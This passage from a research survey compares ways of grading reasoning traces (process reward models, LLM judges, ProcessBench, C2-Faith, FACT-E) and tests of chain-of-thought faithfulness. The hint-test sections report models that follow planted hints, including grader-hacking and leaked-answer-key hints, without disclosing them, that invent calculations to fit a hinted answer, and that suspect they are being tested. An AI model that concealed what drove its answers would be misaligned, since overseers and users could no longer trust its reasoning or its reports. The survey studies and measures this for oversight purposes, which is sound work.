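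The choice of threshold can also make a PRM look better than it is. For PRMs without a built-in threshold, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the one that gives the best result on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which is also part of the test. It is cleaner to choose the threshold on separate traces, as *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did with 40 labelled traces set aside in each subject.

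### Graders that write out their reasoning

An ordinary PRM has to judge a step in a single pass. A generative PRM first writes an analysis of the step, so it can redo a calculation before judging the step.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) describes a grader of this kind. For each step, the grader writes about whether the step is consistent with earlier ones, whether later steps use it, whether it is relevant to the question and whether it is correct. It then gives a verdict, which is added to the input for grading the next step. Unlike most PRMs, it also reads the rest of the trace before judging a step.

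GPRM-4B scored 74.3 on ProcessBench after its full training, the same as GenPRM-7B, a larger generative PRM from 2025. An ordinary PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Zhang and colleagues give no ProcessBench result for a stronger ordinary PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but Sun and colleagues measured it at 73.5. Good training data may therefore matter about as much as written reasoning on ProcessBench. GPRM-4B has a clearer lead on PRMBench, a collection of PRM800K traces with deliberately inserted errors, where it scored 73.9 against 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

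Much of GPRM's performance depends on seeing the later steps. Without them, an earlier version of the 4-billion-parameter grader scored 56.3 on ProcessBench, down from 72.3. Zhang and colleagues argue that a grader that can't see later steps mistakes useful detours for errors. In their analysis, showing the grader these steps reduced how often it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases.

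However, a grader that accepts a false statement because the model later recovers is no longer measuring strict logical validity.

General-purpose judges also tend to improve when they reason first. Sun and colleagues tested models with and without "thinking", a long reasoning trace that the judge writes before its reply. On ProcessBench, thinking raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 54.1 to 73.6 and GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 80.1, but Gemini-3.8-flash only from 83.4 to 84.4. But on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some facts, thinking lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 19.0 to 5.8.

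### Current scores

These benchmark scores are F1 scores. For ProcessBench, Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, describe F1 as a balance between sensitivity to errors and the tendency to flag correct reasoning. If a grader finds the exact first error in a share a of the faulty traces and passes a share b of the correct ones, then:

- F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that approves everything has a = 0 and scores 0, however many of the traces are correct.

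LSR-Ben extends the test beyond mathematics. It has 3,595 traces from four scientific and five logical fields. For every trace, at least two of three annotators agreed on the first error or agreed that there was none. The table gives results published in 2026, and the LLM judges ran with thinking on. The two generative PRM scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Sun and colleagues.

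| Grader | Type | Year of grader | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | LLM judge | 2026 | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LLM judge | 2025 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | LLM judge | 2026 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 2025 | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 2025 | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| GPRM-14B | Generative PRM | 2026 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 2025 | 74.3 | Not reported |
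| VersaPRM | PRM trained beyond mathematics | 2025 | 51.5 | 34.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also list a ProcessBench score of 87.9, higher than any in the table, for o1-mini, a model from 2024. This shows that a difference of a few points between two papers means little, but not that newer judges are worse, since the prompts and settings may differ.

Scores drop far more for PRMs than for LLM judges outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B falls from 78.3 to 37.4, probably because its training data were mathematical. VersaPRM, which is much smaller but was trained on broader data, does nearly as well on LSR-Ben. A PRM that Pisano and Navigli trained with planning problems scored 28.8, only slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 26.5.

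PRMs and LLM judges also make different mistakes. On the faulty LSR-Ben traces, the four best PRMs missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average and flagged an earlier, supposedly correct step 22.7% of the time. The four best LLM judges with thinking off missed the first error 26.6% of the time on average and flagged an earlier step 28.6% of the time. PRMs were weakest on errors of outside knowledge, missing 67.2% of them, while LLM judges were weakest on calculation errors.

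GPT-5.5 without thinking flagged an earlier step than the annotators did in 41.7% of faulty traces. The benchmark counts every such disagreement against the judge, but some of these flags may point to real errors that the annotators missed. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, and a strong model could know more than they did about some questions.

### Transfer between criteria

A grader that is good at one criterion may be poor at another. Lee and Hockenmaier examined this by comparing the same graders' published scores on pairs of criteria.

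Logical validity and groundedness were only weakly correlated on REVEAL. A grader designed to decide whether one sentence supports another was accurate on groundedness but scored more than 10 points lower than LLM judges on logical validity. Checking a claim against a supplied paragraph seems to be a different skill from checking an inference.

Logical validity and coherence were closely related on PRMBench. Graders that were good at spotting contradictions between steps were usually also good at spotting missing premises.

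For utility, Lee and Hockenmaier compared ProcessBench scores with performance in best-of-N selection, where a grader picks one of N sampled traces and is scored on whether that trace's answer is correct. The relation was weaker, with one score accounting for 69% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.69). This may overstate how much the two skills overlap, because a stronger base model can improve both scores. Among PRMs built on the same base model, those trained for utility were much worse at finding invalid steps. Filtering the training data by both criteria produced a strong PRM.

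Utility training, for instance, does little to make a PRM mark down S2 in the $18 variant, because the answer is still correct. Conversely, the results in *GPRM* suggest that better error detection brings only modest gains in selection. Math-PSA-7B scored 40.3 on ProcessBench and GPRM-14B scored 75.8, but when each picked the best of eight traces, average answer accuracy was 47.2% and 51.0%, respectively. Taking the most common of the eight answers, with no grader, gave 48.0%.

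### C2-Faith

Benchmarks built from naturally occurring errors depend on annotators to find them. Mittal and Arike (2026) instead insert errors at known positions in *C2-Faith* to test whether judges assess the reasoning or only its plausibility. They call the two properties they test causal and coverage faithfulness. In this report's terms, these are logical validity and coherence, not faithfulness.

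Mittal and Arike took 450 PRM800K traces in which human labelers had marked every step positive. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each trace to be plausible but inconsistent with the step before, for example by changing "add" to "subtract". All other steps stayed the same, much as in the $18 variant, so the ending gives no sign of the inserted error.

The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. In one task, the judge was given the preceding steps and decided whether the target step followed. In another, it was given the whole trace and had to locate the error. Each judge also did both tasks on the original traces, which gave a false-alarm rate.

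| Measure | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejected the original step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Reported an error in the altered trace | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Located it exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reported an error in the original trace | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also rejected the most correct ones. When given whole traces, every judge reported errors in at least 40% of the original traces. False alarms rise when a judge has to check a median of 13 steps instead of one. The prompt, which Mittal and Arike did not vary, may also have encouraged judges to report errors. A few of the original traces may contain errors that the human labelers missed.

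With false-alarm rates this high, a reported error is weak evidence when errors are rare. Suppose one trace in ten is faulty and o4-mini grades whole traces at the rates in the table. Of 1,000 traces, it would flag about 94 faulty ones and 364 correct ones, so about one flag in five would be right.

When the judges reported an error in an altered trace, the step they identified was within two steps of the actual error 76% to 81% of the time. On average they placed the error too early, probably because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

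To test coverage, Mittal and Arike deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps and had judges score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% removed, the judges' average scores were still 2.95, 3.29 and 2.91, compared with a reference average of 2.17. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, not humans, though it had the complete trace and the list of deleted steps. A reader might also have been able to supply some of the deleted steps. Still, the judges' scores barely matched the reference ranking, with correlations of 0.33 at best.

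These results suggest that logical validity and coherence may not always be as closely related as they are on PRMBench. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best at catching altered steps but the worst at noticing gaps. Spotting one missing premise may be easier than estimating how much of an argument is missing.

### Biases of judges

Knowing the final answer may bias a judge's verdicts on the steps. A correct answer makes a dubious step look harmless, and a wrong answer encourages the judge to look for a faulty step. C2-Faith gives indirect evidence that this effect isn't overwhelming, since judges reported errors far more often in altered traces than in originals with the same ending. A direct test would compare judges' verdicts on the same faulty step shown with a correct ending, a wrong ending and no ending.

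The evidence that judges favour fluent text is better. Mittal and Arike found that the altered steps o4-mini caught had more mathematical symbols than those it accepted. The accepted steps more often used procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and the judge's explanations tended to be bare assertions that the step followed. Its generous coverage scores fit this pattern, because a trace can read smoothly even when most of its middle is missing.

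Judges may also endorse their own steps, which Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call self-affirmation bias in *FACT-E*. In their example, a model works out 1 raised to an enormous power. One trace correctly applies the rule that 1 to any power is 1, while another first cites the irrelevant rule that any number to the power 0 is 1. Ordinary self-assessment gave both traces similarly high scores.

### How FACT-E tries to remove the bias

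FACT-E has a judge compare a continuation with a corrupted version of it, rather than decide whether the continuation is good on its own. To create the corrupted version, FACT-E keeps the trace up to and including step i, and a language model writes a new continuation from there with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step or a wrong operation.

If the pens trace is cut after S2, the judge compares the original S3 and S4 with a corrupted ending such as "$20 + $16 = $36". Both endings are model-written text in the same style, so any bonus the judge gives to such text applies to both and cancels out. FACT-E treats the added noise as an instrumental variable, which in statistics is an outside influence used to separate a real effect from hidden common causes.

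For a trace of L steps and a set E of error types, the intra-chain score is the share of comparisons the original wins:

- F = (1 / (|E|(L − 1))) Σᵢ Σₑ 1[original continuation preferred to version with error e]

Four steps and two error types give six comparisons. If the original wins five, F is 0.83. The judge also decides several times whether the trace leads to the correct answer, and the average confidence of its positive verdicts is a second score, C. The final score is R = F × C.

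The bias cancels only if the inserted flaw is the only difference that matters to the judge. In Sun, Zuo and colleagues' worked example, the corrupted continuation also changes the answer, from √51 to 10. A judge could prefer the original because it recognises the right answer, without checking the steps. The comparison is also relative, so a weak argument can beat a worse one. An error before the cut appears in both versions and may not affect the comparison.

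The main test of FACT-E was how often the answer was correct when it chose among sampled traces. Across 12 combinations of four models and three question sets, the standard version ranked first or second in eight. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, accuracy with FACT-E was 86.6%, compared with 78.7% for a plain trace and 83.3% for the best competing method. With DeepSeek-V3 on the same problems, FACT-E and a method that rewrites the prompt were practically tied at 94.8%. With GPT-4o-mini on grade-school problems, the standard version was slightly worse than a plain trace.

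FACT-E therefore seems useful for choosing answers, though the gains are uneven. It is less certain that FACT-E isolates the dependence between steps. Selection uses R, which includes the judge's assessment of the answer, so accuracy could rise even if F contributed little. A stronger test would compare F alone with human step labels, or with errors inserted at known positions, as in C2-Faith.

### Scoring the text without a judge

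Another way to avoid a judge's biases is to compute a score from properties of the text. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes such a method, MarODE. It uses models that turn sentences into numbers and compare their meanings, but it doesn't prompt an LLM judge.

MarODE is a weighted sum of three parts. The coherence part represents each step as a list of numbers and simulates a random walk that is more likely to move between steps with similar meanings. The walk is Markovian, meaning that each move depends only on the current step. The trace scores well if the walk often moves between neighbouring steps. The quality part penalises repetition and uses an ordinary differential equation (ODE) to track whether the steps keep heading in one direction. The evidence part rewards steps that the supplied evidence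 supports and penalises those it contradicts.

Three expert evaluators rated 600 traces from four datasets. Nandi and colleagues used Somers' D to measure how well each method agreed with the evaluators. Somers' D is roughly the share of pairs of traces that a method ranks in the same order as the evaluators, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. Random ranking gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

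| Dataset | MarODE | LLM judge | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science explanations) | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| ProofWriter (logical proofs) | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

MarODE did better than the LLM judge on all four datasets, although ReCEval, an older automatic metric, did better than MarODE on StrategyQA. The agreement is still low. Without ties, a D of 0.34 means ranking 67% of pairs correctly, and 0.19 means about 59%. The judge's near-zero D values could arise if it gave almost every trace the same rating, so they may reflect that judge and its scale more than LLM judges in general.

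On GSM8K, the coherence part alone scored 0.18, almost as high as the full method. This part measures similarity between steps and doesn't check arithmetic, so changing "$16" to "$18" in the pens trace would probably hardly affect its score.

### Cost per trace

The compute a grader needs depends on how many times it processes the trace and how much text it generates. The figures below include both published measurements and counts derived from each method's design. Where a figure depends on trace length, it is for a 13-step trace.

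| Method | Typical cost per trace |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, whole trace or first error | 1 call |
| LLM judge, step by step | 13 calls |
| Ordinary PRM | 1 pass, with no written output |
| GPRM-4B | About 19,300 tokens and 17.8 seconds on eight H20 processors |
| FACT-E, standard, two error types | About 51 calls |
| FACT-E, lightweight, two error types | About 15 calls |
| Three human annotators, LSR-Ben | About 30 minutes and $6 |

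A single call can still use many tokens if the judge generates reasoning before its verdict. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 output tokens for this. The GPRM figure counts both input and output tokens and is an average per problem on short benchmark traces. Including later steps in GPRM's input added only 9.6% to the token count for finished traces. It added 71.7% when GPRM guided a search, because the model generating the traces then had to complete every candidate before GPRM could grade it.

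The FACT-E counts assume one call per corrupted continuation, one per comparison and three for the answer check. The standard version makes 12 cuts in a 13-step trace, and the lightweight version samples three.

### Whether a judge can replace experts

These costs are a reason to replace experts with judges. The argument for doing so assumes that expert labels are the best available measure of logical validity. If a judge agrees with experts on a sample of traces as often as experts agree with each other, its labels on that sample are about as good as theirs. If new traces resemble the sample, the judge's labels should be about as good there too, so experts are no longer needed to label them.

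Human experts and a model judge can have the same rate of agreement but different patterns of errors. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Three calls to a judge that is also right 90% of the time may all make the same mistakes, in which case their majority vote is still right only 90% of the time.

Using different judges helps, but their errors overlap too. In Mittal and Arike's single-step test, the three judges unanimously caught 79.8% of the altered steps. Independent errors would have produced a figure of 72%, so the judges tended to miss the same steps. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge counts, the false-alarm rate is at least 29.6%, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. A judge may also be wrong about the same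 things as the model that wrote the trace, especially if their training data were similar. It will then approve the errors that the model is most likely to make.

The assumption that new traces resemble the sample often fails too. Validating Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on mathematics would have badly misled a researcher about its performance in biology, where it scored 33.6. Changes in style can matter as much as changes in subject. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics were not designed for long traces with backtracking and can give low scores to a mistake followed by a proper correction.

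The argument is weakest for problems beyond the judge's ability. In the results Zhang and colleagues list, Llama-3.3-70B found the exact first error in 72.5% of faulty grade-school solutions but only 28.2% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions, though it still passed 90.5% of the correct Omni-MATH ones. When this judge could not follow a solution, it usually reported no error, so its approval is much weaker evidence for a hard trace than for an easy one.

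A judge can sometimes find a mistake in a solution to a problem it could not solve, since checking one line can be easier than producing the whole argument. To establish that this holds for the traces being studied, researchers need experts to label a fresh sample of them. If the problems are too hard for the experts as well, there are no reliable labels to test the judge against.

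## Testing whether a trace mentions a planted hint

Reading a trace isn't enough to establish what the model relied on, so in the hint test researchers plant a hint that they control and check whether the trace mentions it.

### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each model and question, the procedure was:

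1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace from the second run acknowledges the hint.

For the pens problem, the hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the change is $11. Suppose a model that answered $4 without the hint now writes:

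- (H1) Pens cost $3 for four, so 12 pens are 3 packs.
- (H2) 3 × $3 = $9.
- (H3) $20 − $9 = $11.

The model has swapped the two numbers in the price and doesn't mention the professor. The test counts this trace as unfaithful.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of that paper's experiments, in which the correct option always appeared under the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, without ever mentioning the pattern in their traces, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

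### The mention rate and chance

Let C be the number of cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and M the number of those in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Then:

- Mention rate = M / C

Suppose a model answers 500 questions without a hint, and none of its answers match the one the hint will suggest. When the hint is added, the model switches to the hinted answer on 120 questions, and 48 of those 120 traces mention the hint. The mention rate is 48/120, or 40%.

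Some of these switches may be due to chance, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. If the researchers repeat the 500 questions without the hint and the model gives the "hinted" answer 20 times, then about 20 of the 120 switches would probably have happened anyway. The traces in those cases have no influence to report. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting a baseline:

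- Δ = concealed follow rate − no-hint baseline rate

Both rates are shares of all the questions. Here 72 of the 500 answers (14.4%) follow the hint without mentioning it, and the baseline is 4%, so Δ is 10.4%, or 52 questions. If none of the answers that switched by chance mention the hint, the corrected mention rate is 48/(48 + 52), or 48%.

Young doesn't subtract a baseline. He set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero, so few switches should come from random sampling. But almost any added sentence might make an undecided model switch. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. A model that can solve the pens problem is unlikely to arrive at exactly $11 by accident.

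### Results on older and newer models

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an Anthropic study published in April 2025 by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

Young used the same kinds of hint and found higher rates, with 69.7% overall and a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token explained very little of the variation (R² = 0.07). Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beat DeepSeek-R1 by 15 points, and Qwen3.5-27B beat QwQ-32B by 12.

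These comparisons hold within Young's study, but comparisons with other studies are much less reliable. His figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Barez and colleagues cite a third figure for DeepSeek-R1, 59%, from Chua and Evans.

The October 2026 study with the baseline correction covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than the baseline, often without disclosing it. For complex hints, which take some computation to use, the rate of following without disclosure fell close to the baseline for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always disclosed them. This fits the view that a model can hide a hint's influence more easily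 when it doesn't need the trace to use the hint.

The result also depends on whether researchers read the trace or the final reply. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of traces and none of its replies. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

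### Three classifiers on the same traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 traces to determine whether each trace acknowledged the hint. In every case, the model had switched to the hinted answer.

The simplest classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, began with the same patterns. If none matched, a panel of three language models classified the trace by majority vote. The third was a single LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

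The pattern search classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Claude 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is uncertain because Young's breakdown by model is consistent with it, but his breakdown by hint type implies about 82%. The table therefore compares only the pipeline and Claude.

| Type of hint | What the hint tells the model | Pipeline | Claude | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
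| Sycophancy | A professor believes the answer is X | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | The model chose X in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | Tags on the question give X as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | X comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects X | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

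The difference was largest for the professor hint. The pipeline passed 883 traces that Claude failed, while Claude passed only two that the pipeline failed. In a typical disputed trace, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The pipeline passes this trace because it mentions the professor, but Claude fails it for presenting the professor's view as incidental.

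Young considers both readings defensible and calls them "mention" and "dependence". The stricter reading seems closer to faithfulness because the test keeps only cases in which the answer changed to match the hint. Unless that change was due to chance, a trace that describes B as reached independently is inaccurate. The looser reading is useful for finding out whether a reader would have learned that there was a hint.

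The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). *Lie to Me* calls the rankings stable, which is hard to reconcile with these results, although Seed-1.6-Flash came last on both lists.

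Young recommends that researchers apply at least two classifiers to the same traces, report a range instead of a single figure, and describe their classifiers in full, including any judge's prompt. Young also advises caution when comparing figures from papers that used different classifiers. A second classifier needn't cost much, since Claude judged all 10,276 traces for $48.99. However, the study has no human labels, so it shows how far the classifiers disagree but not which one is most accurate.

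Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) followed much the same advice in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, where two judges applied identical instructions to traces from 15 open-weight models. GPT-5.6-Luna gave every model a higher rate than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but the two judges ranked the models fairly similarly (correlation 0.846). The identical instructions may have helped keep the rankings close.

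### From an unmentioned hint to an unfaithful trace

To get from a missing mention to a verdict of unfaithfulness, researchers need an argument like this:

1. The model gave a different answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it.
2. So the hint caused the change.
3. So the model relied on the hint.
4. The trace does not mention the hint.
5. A faithful trace mentions anything that changed the answer.
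6. Therefore the trace is unfaithful.

The step from 1 to 2 fails when the switch was due to chance, and a poor classifier can get 4 wrong. Better experiments can reduce both problems, but they can't settle 5, which depends partly on what researchers want "faithful" to mean.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject 5. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. A trace is incomplete if it omits something the model relied on, and unfaithful if what it does contain misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

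H1 to H3 could be either incomplete or unfaithful. The professor's figure may have led the model to misread the price and then work out $11 from the misread price. In that case the trace is incomplete, because it omits the cause of the misreading, but its steps did produce the answer. Or the model may have copied $11 from the hint and made up a calculation to fit, in which case the trace is unfaithful. The trace fails the hint test in both cases.

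### Zaman and Srivastava's evidence

Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and gemma-3-4b, using three sets of everyday and science questions. The test classed roughly 80% or more of the traces as unfaithful for every model, question set and type of hint. They then applied other measures of faithfulness to the traces that failed.

One measure replaces the trace with "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. When the hint marked the suggested answer with black squares, about 60% of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that had failed the hint test on one question set passed this one. Another measure trains the model to forget a single step and counts the trace as faithful if this changes the answer the model gives without a trace. In every setting, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that could be tested passed.

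Pass rates were much lower in other settings. With the professor hint on StrategyQA's multi-step questions, none of gemma-3-4b's 83 failed traces passed either test. When a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, received the answer in metadata tags, only 1 of 659 failed traces passed the "..." test. So some traces that omit a hint affect the answer, but others apparently don't.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They sampled 128 traces per question and kept the n traces that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is:

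- faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b's score approached 0.9 at k = 16. With the other two hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because faithful@k rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If 2 of 10 traces mention it, those same 10 traces score 0.20 at k = 1 and 0.67 at k = 4. In the single-trace test, gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor 17% to 20% of the time. If each trace had an independent 17% chance of mentioning him, the score for 16 traces would be about 0.95. The same model mentioned the metadata hint about 0.5% of the time, which would give a score of only 0.08. Different mention rates could therefore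 produce both the steep curve and the flat one. Faithful@16 also gives credit if any of 16 traces mentions the hint, but a reader normally sees only one trace.

### Hints that act through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava have stronger evidence from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has directly on the answer from the effect it has by changing the trace. Let x be the plain question and c its trace, let xₕ be the hinted question and cₕ its trace, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions:

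- Direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- Indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives $11 a probability of 2% after the plain pens question and its original trace. Adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 10%, a direct effect of 8 points. Leaving the hint out and replacing the trace with H1 to H3 raises it from 2% to 62%, an indirect effect of 60 points. In this example, the hint acts mainly through the written steps, although none of them mentions it.

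With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every question set, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for gemma-3-4b on two question sets, and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. Metadata hints acted mostly directly, as one would expect if the model simply copied the answer. The larger models also showed indirect effects in several settings, but for Qwen-3-32B the indirect effect under metadata hints was negative, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

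These results are good evidence that a trace can causally affect the answer even when it omits a hint, but they don't show that the trace is faithful. If the model made up H1 to H3 to justify a copied answer, reading those steps after the plain question could still make it more likely to answer $11.

The LLM judge in this study was also weak. On 100 cases the researchers labelled themselves, it passed only 31% of the traces that admitted the hint's influence, and only 36% of the traces it passed admitted that influence. The hint test may therefore have failed many traces that should have passed. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the "..." and forgetting tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

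### The case against treating traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues set a higher standard. They call a trace faithful only if it is procedurally sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They don't apply the last condition too strictly, and accept that a useful trace need not match the internal computation one to one.

Barez and colleagues, like Zaman and Srivastava, start from the fact that a model computes along many paths at once. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the result, recognise it from the multiplication table and carry out the division. A written account describes at most one of these paths. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that it is unreasonable to demand a complete account, while Barez and colleagues conclude that people should not treat the account as an explanation without further checks.

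Barez and colleagues also describe a case that incompleteness doesn't explain well. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4. An analysis of its internal computation indicated that the hint had determined the answer and the written steps had little effect on it. Barez and colleagues consider such cases dangerous because people rely on traces in serious settings. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

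Both sides agree that traces can be useful, that some are unfaithful and that researchers should verify them with causal tests. They disagree about how much a trace may omit. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that, in practice, a trace has enough detail if an outside observer can use it to reproduce the model's answer. H1 to H3 meet that standard, since anyone who follows them gets $11. But Barez and colleagues want explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour, and a reader of H1 to H3 would have no reason to expect the answer to change to $4 when the professor's opinion is removed.

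Leaving out the hint is a serious omission for someone overseeing a model, whether the trace is called incomplete or unfaithful. The test selects cases in which the hint changed the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes the omission as incompleteness. It also tests whether an explanation helps an independent predictor forecast the model's answer to a related input, which is a better measure for oversight.

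### Planted hints and ordinary questions

In ordinary use, a model may be influenced by many weak cues, by associations from training or by helpful information, rather than by a single planted hint that points to a wrong answer. How often a model mentions a cue seems to depend heavily on whether the cue is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

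How a cue reaches the model also matters. Gema and colleagues gave models cues about a person's preferences, such as their politics, and then asked questions whose answers could lean either way. The cue appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue.

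All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo-3.1-32B. A high mention rate for explicit hints in the question may therefore overestimate how often an AI agent would mention hints when it gets most of its information through tools.

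A planted cue can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. Gema and colleagues flagged signs of this suspicion in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's transcripts where the user's message contained an explicit cue, although on 11 of the 15 models the share stayed below 5% in every condition. Excluding the flagged transcripts barely changed the gap between user messages and tools.

Low mention rates don't necessarily carry over to other problems either. A hint that states the answer lets the model skip the reasoning, so a test using one is weak evidence about problems that the model can solve only by working through the steps. The October 2026 results on complex hints suggest that models conceal less in such cases. Unfaithful traces still occur without planted hints, though. Barez and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models silently correcting their own errors on ordinary mathematics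 problems. In one example, the model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without comment. A mention rate from a hint test doesn't show how common such traces are.

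## Removing or altering steps and watching the answer

Causal ablation alters the trace itself and, unlike the hint test, needs no hint planted in the question, so researchers can use it on traces from ordinary problems.

### Four ways to alter a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that most later work builds on. The main model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with traces averaging four sentences. After each original or altered trace, the researchers prompted the model for its single most likely answer.

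Researchers cut a trace short by keeping only the opening steps and asking for the answer immediately. They repeat this for every possible number of opening steps, starting with none. If a model answers $4 to the pens problem after S1 alone, S2 to S4 made no difference to its answer. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled.

To insert a mistake, researchers have another model write a wrong version of one step. They delete everything after it and let the tested model continue. In the pens trace, S2 becomes "4 × $4 = $18". The tested model then writes its own S3 and S4, and should answer $2 if it relies on the written total.

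In the paraphrase test, a model rewords the opening steps without seeing the question, and the tested model continues from the reworded steps. S1 might become "Twelve pens make four packs." This tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. If it does, accuracy should fall when the wording changes.

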